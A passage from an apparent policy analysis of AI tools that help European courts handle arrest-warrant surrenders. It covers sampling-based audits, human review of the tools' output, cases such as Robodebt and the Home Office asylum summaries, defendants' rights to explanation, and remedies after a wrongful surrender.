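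A court also has to be able to stop using its tool. In July 2025, the Dutch inspectorate told the probation service about its first findings on OxRec. The inspectorate thought it made sense to halt the tool if the service couldn't fix the faults quickly, but the service said this would seriously disrupt its work. The service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. At the usual rate, staff would have used it about 25,000 times in those seven months, although the service had begun to correct the software. A court could avoid this dependence by working without its tool for a week each year.

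### Checking files without a flag

Flagged files are the easiest to audit because judges already examine the flags. But an auditor who reads only those files will never find a warrant that the tool should have flagged and didn't. In the invented example, the tool missed grounds in 66 of the 8,996 unflagged warrants, or 0.73%.

If a share p of the unflagged files contains a missed ground, the chance that n random files contain none is (1 − p)^n. When p is about 0.73%, that chance is 0.9927^100, or 48%, for 100 files, so an auditor who read 100 files and found nothing wrong would learn very little. The auditor would need to read about 407 files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed ground.

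| Unflagged files | Number | Missed grounds | Share | Files needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 8,996 | 66 | 0.73% | 407 |
| Ordinary | 7,222 | 21 | 0.29% | 1,029 |
| Poorly translated | 1,774 | 45 | 2.5% | 117 |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the error rate when an auditor checks n files and finds no errors. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with that result is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 files with no errors, the true rate could still be 3%, which would mean about 270 missed grounds in the unflagged files. After 300, the upper bound is 1%.

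This bound assumes that auditors notice every missed ground in the files. If they find only 80%, the bound rises to 3/(0.8 × n), and they need 375 clean files to reach a bound of 1%.

A court that wants the same assurance for each group needs many more files. A bound of 1% requires 300 clean files per group, which comes to 600 for two groups and 7,800 if warrants from each of the 26 other member states form a separate group. Splitting each state's warrants into two groups by translation quality would double that total to 15,600, more than twice the number of surrender proceedings that all executing states reported for 2023. Courts will have to pool their results, choose a few groups in advance, or accept a looser bound.

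An auditor must read even more files to estimate the error rate than to find one error. Suppose an auditor finds three missed grounds in 400 unflagged files. The best estimate for all 8,996 is 67, very close to the true number, but the 95% range runs from about 14 to nearly 200. Given the 534 grounds that the tool found, its miss rate could be from 3% to 27%.

The auditor can learn more from the same work by oversampling the files where errors are likely. With 200 poorly translated files and 200 ordinary ones, the expected number of missed grounds in the sample rises from about three to almost six. The auditor must then weight the results, because each poorly translated file represents about 9 files and each ordinary one about 36. Without weights, the auditor would report a rate of 1.4%, almost double the real one.

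### When lawyers disagree about the answer

All these calculations require someone to decide whether the tool was right. Suppose two lawyers independently read 1,000 files and each finds a ground in 60, but only 40 of those files are the same. They agree on 96% of all files, but on only half of the 80 files in which either of them found a ground. Their 4% disagreement rate is several times the 0.73% error rate that the audit is meant to measure, so the result could depend mainly on how they settle their differences.

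The lawyers should first find out why they disagree. If one overlooked a page, they can correct the label. In that case, they can also use the overlap to estimate how many grounds they both missed. If all 80 grounds are valid and the lawyers missed grounds independently, the estimated total is 60 × 60 / 40 = 90, so about 10 remain undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, since a ground that is hard for one lawyer to find is usually hard for the other.

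If reviewers read the law differently, a majority vote can make an open question look settled. The Stanford audit of debt judgments used the majority answer of three law students, which is reasonable for a checklist of court requirements but less so for an unsettled point of EU law. An auditor can mark such cases as contested and report the error rate twice, once with the tool's answers to them counted as right and once as wrong. If the tool stays within its error limit only when those answers are counted as right, the court needs a legal ruling more than another sample.

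For optional grounds, the lawyers should label only whether the ground is available, because an auditor who marked judges down for how they used the ground would be acting as an appeal court. The panel should include lawyers who usually defend requested persons and lawyers who usually prosecute, and none of them should know what the tool or the judge concluded.

### Measuring the reviewers

An override rate, like an agreement rate, means little unless the auditor knows when the tool was wrong. Suppose two judges each review 200 cases with known answers. The tool is wrong in 20 of them, and each judge overrides it 24 times.

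| | Overrides when the tool is wrong | Overrides when the tool is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First judge | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 180 (4%) |
| Second judge | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 180 (11%) |

Both judges have an override rate of 12%, but the first corrects most of the tool's errors, while the second mostly rejects good advice. An auditor should also count false flags and missed grounds separately.

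The known answers can come either from closed cases that independent lawyers have relabelled or from planted errors. Relabelled cases are more realistic, but with a missed ground in 0.73% of unflagged files, the lawyers would have to read about 2,700 of those files to find 20 real misses. Planted errors are therefore the only practical way to test how often judges notice a missed ground.

A score for one judge is very uncertain. If a judge catches 8 of 10 planted errors, the 95% range for the true rate is roughly 44% to 97%. For 80 of 100, it is 71% to 87%. A court could reach 100 by combining the results of ten judges, which would be enough to assess its review process but not to rank the judges. Individual results are still useful as private feedback.

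Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast such experiments with checklists. A checklist turns Article 14 of the AI Act into items for an auditor to tick off, such as whether reviewers have learned about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can satisfy every item without effective review. Experiments measure whether reviewers detect errors, but they need specialists, and the results may not hold in another setting or after an update. It is also unclear how often to repeat them. Langer and colleagues add that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since an organisation can always justify its choices afterwards.

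They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment if a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. The Dutch probation service told staff in its training material that the algorithms only supplemented their judgment and that they could depart from the result, which would satisfy many checklists. But it also told them in a training podcast that their own judgment was as reliable as a coin toss, and staff saw OxRec's result in the software immediately before entering their final assessment. A court should use the checklist to find obvious gaps and, even if it finds no gaps, run a small test with planted errors.

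### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency skips this kind of testing. From 2015 to 2019, the government used tax records to find people who might have been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total. The system divided that total by 26 and treated the average as the person's income in each fortnight.

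Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The system averaged their yearly income of A$13,000 to A$500 a fortnight, including the months without work. It would then report an overpayment even though the person had declared everything correctly.

Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year manually. Under the automated scheme, the department sent up to 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, so few people learned of them. The government conceded the point in court only in November 2019. In 2021 the Federal Court put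 the unlawful debts at at least A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them.

The department could have tested averaging before the launch on old cases in which staff had already established each fortnight's income. A small audit after the launch would also have worked, because common errors are much easier to find than rare ones. If only one debt in ten had been wrong, 30 random cases checked against payslips would have had a 96% chance of including at least one wrong debt. Sampling can't establish whether a method is lawful, so the department also needed a lawyer to approve the averaging rule, and it needed to act on the tribunal's rulings.

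### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud or demanded far too much money back from them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The Dutch inspectorate lists the scandal among its reasons for auditing algorithmic tools, though it notes that algorithms were only one cause. The tax authority also applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a small mistake or a missing payment could force a family to repay a whole year's benefit.

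From 2013, a risk model helped to select applications for checks, using facts that included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official then examined the selected files by hand. According to Amnesty International's 2021 investigation, the official didn't know why the model had given an application a high score, and so couldn't judge whether the suspicion had any basis. Parents could go to court, but the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

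The results of a selection model like this can appear to confirm it. Suppose Dutch and foreign applicants each submit 10,000 applications, and 5% of each group's applications contain a mistake. If the authority checks 40% of the foreign applicants' files and 10% of the Dutch applicants' files, it will find 200 mistakes among the foreign applicants and 50 among the Dutch. Anyone who trains the next model on those totals will conclude that foreign applicants make four times as many mistakes.

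A random sample of all applications, including those the model hadn't selected, would have shown whether the difference was real. The authority could also have compared the size of each parent's mistake with the amount it demanded. Reviewing a few dozen files might have been enough to find families who owed tens of thousands of euros over a minor error. In 2017, well before the authority looked for the same pattern elsewhere, the National Ombudsman had criticised the treatment of more than 200 families.

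### AI summaries in British asylum cases

The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the UK, uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a pilot with 334 cases in a test group and 95 in a comparison group. Officials who had summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript. Technical specialists had checked all the summaries beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or lacked information.

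Removing the faulty summaries protected the claimants, but it meant the pilot couldn't show whether officials would notice one. The department instead interviewed 11 users to look for over-reliance. None felt the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of such influence. A test with closed cases and deliberately flawed summaries would have given better evidence without putting any claimant at risk.

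The department also compared samples of decisions from the two groups and found that a similar share were sound, but this comparison could easily have missed a harmful effect. Asylum decisions contain many errors even without AI. A report quoted by EIN, an immigration law information service, found significant or fail errors in 42% of a sample from May 2025. At that rate, even a review of all 429 pilot cases would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the department checked only some of them.

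Officials began using the tool across the asylum system in April 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the department later checked 203 summaries and 45 (22%) failed. If the sample was random, the 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 28%. The department hasn't published its marking form, so the criteria for failure may differ slightly from the pilot's. Still, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, also reports a higher error rate in live use than in the pilot.

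Open Rights Group criticises the department because its experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries from April to July. However, the precision of the overall error rate depends mainly on the number of summaries checked, not their share of the total. About 200 random summaries are plenty to show that an error rate of 22% is worse than one of 9%. They are too few to compare nationalities, because a group that makes up 5% of claimants would contribute only about ten. Checking a sample also doesn't help people whose faulty summaries fall outside it.

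A preset limit could have alerted the department early. Suppose it had decided to stop if 16 or more of the first 100 randomly checked summaries failed. That would happen about 2% of the time if the true failure rate were 9%, and about 95% of the time if it were 22%.

The department relies on other safeguards. In a parliamentary answer, the minister responsible said that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). The department could use its access logs to test whether officials read the evidence, by counting how many opened the full transcript and measuring how long they kept it open. It has promised updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The independent borders inspector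 has asked Open Rights Group for more information about the tools but has not confirmed an inspection.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

The Home Office designed, ran and published the evaluation of its own tools. According to another answer by the minister, a government evaluation taskforce reviewed and agreed the methods (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). The design still left out the faulty summaries. Having an outsider approve the methods is a weaker safeguard than having an outsider choose the cases and check them.

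The AI Act doesn't require such an outsider for warrant tools. Providers assess their own compliance through internal checks and collect the data on how their systems perform in use. When the Act was still a proposal, Mökander and colleagues warned about this reliance on providers and called for stronger institutional safeguards around internal checks and for verifiable criteria. A provider that pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, and has a reason to, because bad results reduce its sales.

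The court also has a stake in the audit, which may reveal that it surrendered people who should have stayed. Ministries, too, can prefer reassurance to measurement. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *No response to hike in errors at employee insurance agency* (2025) concerns incapacity benefits that staff largely process by hand. The minister had agreed with the agency that nearly 100% of these benefits would be correct, which created a false sense of security. The auditors estimated that 32,770 people probably had an incorrect benefit. A court that abandoned its AI tool would still need an audit of its human decisions.

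A national audit office or judicial council could appoint the auditor for a fixed term. The justice ministry would commit the funding in advance and be unable to withdraw it after a bad result. The auditor should choose the sample, see the code and stored cases, and publish without anyone's permission. Formal separation from the ministry helps, but the auditor's actual powers may matter more. The Dutch inspectorate published its findings even though it is part of the justice ministry and one of that ministry's ministers had defended OxRec in 2020.

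Reading 400 unflagged warrants twice, at an hour per reading, would take 800 hours, about half a year's work for one lawyer. That is too much for a small court but manageable for a country or a group of countries that use the same tool. Every few months, the auditor should publish the number of files checked, the errors found and the stopping limit. In the UK, Open Rights Group and two members of parliament needed eleven written questions, letters to and from ministers, and six replies to freedom of information requests to work out how the Home Office was checking its summaries.

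## Giving the affected person the means to contest

Members of parliament could keep questioning the Home Office until it answered. But someone arrested on a European Arrest Warrant may face a final decision within 10 days, in a language they don't speak, and may not know that the court uses software.

### What the person needs to know, and when

| Stage | What the person needs to know about the tool | Why it can't wait |
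| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrest | That the court uses it, and which facts the clerk entered | They can correct a wrong address or date at once |
| Choice whether to consent | What it flagged, left undetermined or didn't check | They may be unable to withdraw consent later |
| Hearing | Which rule and which page led to each finding | Their lawyer can dispute the condition that decided it |
| Decision | Whether the judge departed from the tool, and why | An appeal has to answer the judge's reasons |
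| Appeal | The full stored record | It shows whether a fact, a rule or the review went wrong |

The choice whether to consent is probably the most important stage, since more than half of the people surrendered in 2023 had consented. The man from Setúbal might agree to go to Romania just to get the case over with, unaware that he may be able to serve his sentence in Portugal.

An appeal may also come too late to help. The Court of Justice held in *Jeremy F.* (2013) that EU law allows, but does not require, states to offer an appeal that suspends surrender. Where an appeal doesn't suspend surrender, the defence needs the record before the first ruling.

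In practice the person receives little more than the warrant form and a letter of rights, according to Fair Trials' *European arrest warrant defence toolkit* (2022). Even a second lawyer in the issuing state may struggle to see the case file, which may exist only on paper in another city. That file may be the only place to check whether a summons arrived or a court has already passed final judgment. The second lawyer could use the tool's list of undetermined points to know what to look for, so the court should have the list translated on the first day.

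### Which rights reach a surrender case

| Legal basis | What it offers | Does it cover surrender? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Charter, Article 47 | Effective remedy and fair hearing | Yes |
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 6 | Fair trial, including disclosure of evidence | Generally only the later trial |
| Directive 2012/13, Article 7(1) | Documents essential to challenge detention | Only after surrender |
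| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Explanation of a solely automated decision | No |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 14 | Access to one's personal data | Yes, but states can restrict it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of the tool's role and the decision | Sometimes |

Article 47 is the firmest basis, because a court that executes a warrant is applying EU law. It includes equality of arms, which means each side must be able to present its case without a clear disadvantage to its opponent. If the prosecutor has the tool's report and the defence doesn't, the defence has a strong objection.

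The case for disclosure is less clear if only the judge has the report. Courts often keep law clerks' notes confidential, and a judge might treat the tool's output the same way. But unlike a clerk's note on one case, a tool can repeat the same faulty rule in every case, and an outside supplier may have written that rule. The parties should also be able to comment on material that could influence the decision. A court can disclose the tool's inputs and outputs while keeping its clerks' notes private.

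The Court of Justice has been less generous about access to the issuing state's file. In its 2021 and 2022 rulings in *IR*, it accepted that a person wanted for prosecution may have to wait until after surrender to see the file and challenge the warrant in the issuing state. By contrast, Fair Trials reports that a German appeal court in Karlsruhe considered that people held on Polish warrants should be able to challenge their detention while still in Germany. Their lawyers had been refused the file without valid reasons. *IR* concerns the issuing state's file, so it doesn't entitle an executing court to withhold its own tool's output.

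*A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* collects rulings on disclosure from the European Court of Human Rights. Under these rulings, prosecutors can't decide alone, without safeguards, which evidence is relevant. Withholding the technical details behind an expert report can breach equality of arms. When the evidence is a mass of electronic data, the defence should have a say in the search criteria. However, these principles come from criminal trials, and the court treated surrender as separate from the decision on a criminal charge in *Monedero Angora v. Spain* (2008). A lawyer at a surrender hearing can therefore use them only by analogy.

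### The limits of Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act looks like the obvious solution. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A decision to surrender someone easily meets that test.

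The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, so it may not cover a prosecutor's tool that checks grounds for refusal, or one that qualifies for the exception for minor tasks. It also applies only if the deployer made its decision "on the basis of" the system's output, and a judge could reply that the decision was based on the case file. EU and national law can add exceptions. Article 86 sets no deadline and concerns a decision already taken, so an explanation could arrive after the person has left the country.

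Under the timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Article 86 applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, a court could argue that no warrant tool is legally high-risk.

Giulia Lasagni and Giuseppe Contissa point out in their chapter of the FACILEX book, *Facilitating Judicial Cooperation in the EU* (Lasagni, Contissa and Caianiello, 2025), that Article 86 doesn't entitle anyone to the data and parameters needed to replicate a result. This matters less than it sounds in most warrant cases. Seydou's lawyer needs only the two dates and the words "age below 14", which a decent explanation would include.

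### What counts as an explanation

The leading judgment on explanations concerns a mobile phone operator that refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, and the case went to the EU's highest court.

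In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't qualify. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

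The company had also relied on trade secrets. The Court held that a company must hand the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person can see. Austria's general rule against access that would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with this case-by-case assessment.

This right to an explanation doesn't apply in most surrender cases, because it covers only solely automated decisions under the GDPR. The Law Enforcement Directive's right of access doesn't mention the logic behind a decision, and states can let national criminal procedure govern access to case files. Oddly, someone refused a phone contract therefore has a clearer right to an explanation than someone facing prison abroad.

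A court can still adopt the standard voluntarily. For the man from Setúbal, a good explanation would be: "The clerk entered your Romanian address. With your Portuguese address, the program would have reported that you may be able to serve your sentence here." His lawyer should also receive the proof tree, because a summary that suits a person in custody leaves out details an appeal may need.

### Proposals for an effective remedy

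Lasagni and Contissa (2020), in *When it is (also) algorithms and AI that decide on criminal matters*, asked what would count as an effective remedy against a wholly or partly automated decision. They compared two risk scores. Police in Durham, England, published part of how their tool worked, so outsiders could see that its designers preferred wrongly rating people as high-risk to the opposite error. Outsiders could not check COMPAS in the same way because its owner kept the weights secret. Lasagni and Contissa argued that an effective challenge requires access to the data, the processing methods and the source code.

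Their 2025 chapter is more cautious and examines EncroChat and Sky ECC, two encrypted phone networks that European investigators hacked. In the Sky ECC operation, investigators used an AI tool to decrypt messages and attribute them to defendants. They refused to disclose their tools because they wanted to reuse them. Defendants in countries outside the investigation team received only the messages investigators had selected for their case, and had no part in the selection.

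Lasagni and colleagues accept that complete disclosure is unrealistic in such cases, partly because few defendants could make sense of the material in time. They propose technical checks that work even when part of a system stays secret. In a cryptographic commitment, for example, an authority publishes a fingerprint of its program before it knows the case, so it can later prove it didn't switch programs. They also want more access to data. In Sky ECC cases in the Netherlands, defence lawyers could make a reasoned request and then search part of the wider dataset on the investigators' platform. Finally, they want defence lawyers across Europe to pool their work and deal jointly with agencies such as Europol.

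The technical checks would do little for Seydou. They could prove that the court applied the rule "age below 14" to everyone, but the rule itself was faulty. The case for secrecy is much weaker for a warrant tool than for a decryption tool, because the law is public and nobody can evade an age limit by reading the code. Courts should therefore publish the rules. Pooling errors in a shared list seems the most useful idea, since it would reveal patterns that a lawyer who handles two warrants a year will rarely notice.

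*A Typology* would go further and build defence rights into the software by translating each right, such as the presumption of innocence, into a design requirement. For example, a system would have to log and justify any use of ethnicity data and give the person those records in a language they understand. A warrant tool could prevent the court from closing a case until the defence has received the output. Fair Trials' *Regulating Artificial Intelligence for Use in Criminal Justice Systems* (2022) adds that authorities shouldn't use a system that can't meet minimum standards, including enough transparency for independent scrutiny.

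### Whether the defence should use the same tool

Giving the defence access to the court's tool would remove an obvious imbalance. A lawyer could correct a fact, run the case again and show the judge that the answer changes. But if the lawyer also trusts the tool, perhaps nobody will look for the grounds it misses.

In the invented example with careful review, the court loses 80 of 600 valid grounds. The tool missed about a third of these, and judges dismissed the rest even though the tool had correctly flagged them. The table adds a defence lawyer to every case and uses assumed success rates.

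| How the lawyer works | Dismissed flags won back | Missed grounds found | Grounds still lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the tool | 50% | 50% | 40 |
| Relies on the tool | 80% | 10% | 34 |
| Reads the file first, then uses the tool | 80% | 50% | 24 |

The tool helps the lawyer defend its correct flags, so even a lawyer who relies on it does slightly better here than one without it. But the lawyer who relies on it finds few of the grounds it missed. Reading the file before using the tool lets a lawyer defend the correct flags and still find missed grounds, although a lawyer paid a small fixed fee may not have time.

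A better option is to give the defence the court's tool and a second one with independently written rules. If two teams have already encoded the law to check each other's work, the second set of rules already exists, and a bar association could maintain it. The court and prosecutor must not be able to see what the lawyer types into either tool, because the questions could reveal the defence strategy.

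### A notice for the requested person

This draft is for the man from Setúbal. The court would give it to him in Romanian before he decides whether to consent, and an interpreter would read it aloud. The page numbers and the unreadable page are invented.

> **This court used a computer program to check your case**
>
> Romania wants Portugal to send you there to serve a two-year prison sentence. The program looks for legal reasons not to send you. A judge in Lisbon, not the program, will decide.
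>
> **Information we gave the program**
>
> - You live in Romania (warrant, page 1).
> - You received the letter about your trial in person (warrant, page 3).
>
> If anything is wrong or missing, tell your lawyer or the judge. If you live in Portugal, say so now.
>
> **What the program found**
>
> - **Your home:** It found no home in Portugal. If you live here, you may be able to serve your sentence here.
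> - **Your trial:** According to one paper, someone left the letter with a neighbour. If you did not know about the trial, the judge may be able to refuse to send you.
> - **Earlier judgments:** It could not determine whether another court has already judged you for the same acts. We cannot read page 9.
> - **Not checked:** It did not check prison conditions or whether the courts treated you fairly.
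>
> **What you can do**
>
> - Speak to a lawyer before you agree to go. You may not be able to change your mind.
> - Ask for a lawyer in Romania too. Ask us about legal aid and a free interpreter.
> - Ask for the program's full report. We will give it to your lawyer today.
> - Tell the judge at your hearing if you disagree with the program's findings.
>
> **After the decision**
>
> The judge will explain in writing where he or she disagreed with the program's findings. We will tell you whether you can appeal, the last day to do it, and whether you can stay in Portugal while you wait.

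The court should test the notice on people who have been through surrender proceedings. If they can't say which facts to check after reading it, the wording needs more work.

### From one successful challenge to everyone affected

If Seydou's lawyer spots the error in time and an Italian appeal court refuses surrender, Seydou is protected, but the software would still apply the wrong rule to the next teenager. Australia's government lost individual Robodebt cases for years without changing its method, so courts need a procedure for correcting the software when an appeal reveals an error.

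The appeal court should send its ruling to whoever maintains the tool, and the maintainer should suspend the rule and reply publicly by a fixed date. A lawyer should also be able to report an error directly, because the appeal court may decide the case on another point and never mention the tool.

The maintainer then needs a precise search. Let a be the person's age on the legally relevant date, e the age that the clerk entered, and L the age of criminal responsibility in the executing state. The printed rule missed a ground if

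a < L and e ≥ 14,

and raised a false flag if

a ≥ L and e < 14.

The first search finds Seydou, and the second finds any 13-year-old whom France wrongly refused to surrender. Every court that uses the tool should run both searches, because a mistake in a shared rule can affect cases in every country that uses it. Each court should then contact the people it finds and their lawyers, and publish the number of cases.

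### After a wrongful surrender

Once the person has left, the available remedies depend on which ground the court missed.

| Missed ground | What the person may still be able to do |
| --- | --- |
| 3(2), earlier final judgment | Rely on that judgment in the issuing state, because the EU Charter restricts second trials |
| 3(3), age | Little, if the issuing state's own age limit is lower |
| 4(4), expired time limit | Little, if the issuing state's own time limit is still running |
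| 4(6), residence | Ask to serve the sentence in the state where they live |
| 4a, absence from trial | Ask for a new trial, if the authorities didn't properly inform them of the first |

Seydou is in one of the worst positions. French law allows the prosecution of 13-year-olds, and he can't rely on the Italian age limit in a French court.

Compensation is also uncertain, because the Framework Decision contains no scheme for it. The Decision requires the issuing state to deduct time spent in custody during surrender proceedings from any later sentence, but this does not help someone who is acquitted. National compensation schemes for wrongful detention vary, and each of the two states may argue that the other should pay.

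Article 5(5) of the European Convention on Human Rights requires compensation for unlawful detention, but a court's mistake doesn't automatically make detention under a valid court order unlawful. Under the Court of Justice's *Köbler* judgment (2003), a state may have to pay damages when its court of last instance manifestly breaches EU law. This test is hard to meet, and many warrant cases never reach such a court.

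The Law Enforcement Directive provides compensation for unlawful processing of personal data, which could help if a clerk entered a false address. It fits Seydou's case badly because he really was 14 when the clerk entered his age. A claim against the software supplier is also difficult. The EU's new product liability rules cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not loss of liberty.

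A state that introduces a warrant tool should therefore create its own compensation fund. The fund could pay a fixed daily amount whenever a later review finds that the state's court surrendered someone when the law required it to refuse, without requiring proof that the clerk, the judge or the supplier was at fault. Where the grounds for refusal were optional, the judge might have ordered surrender anyway, so the fund could pay a smaller sum for the lost chance of refusal.
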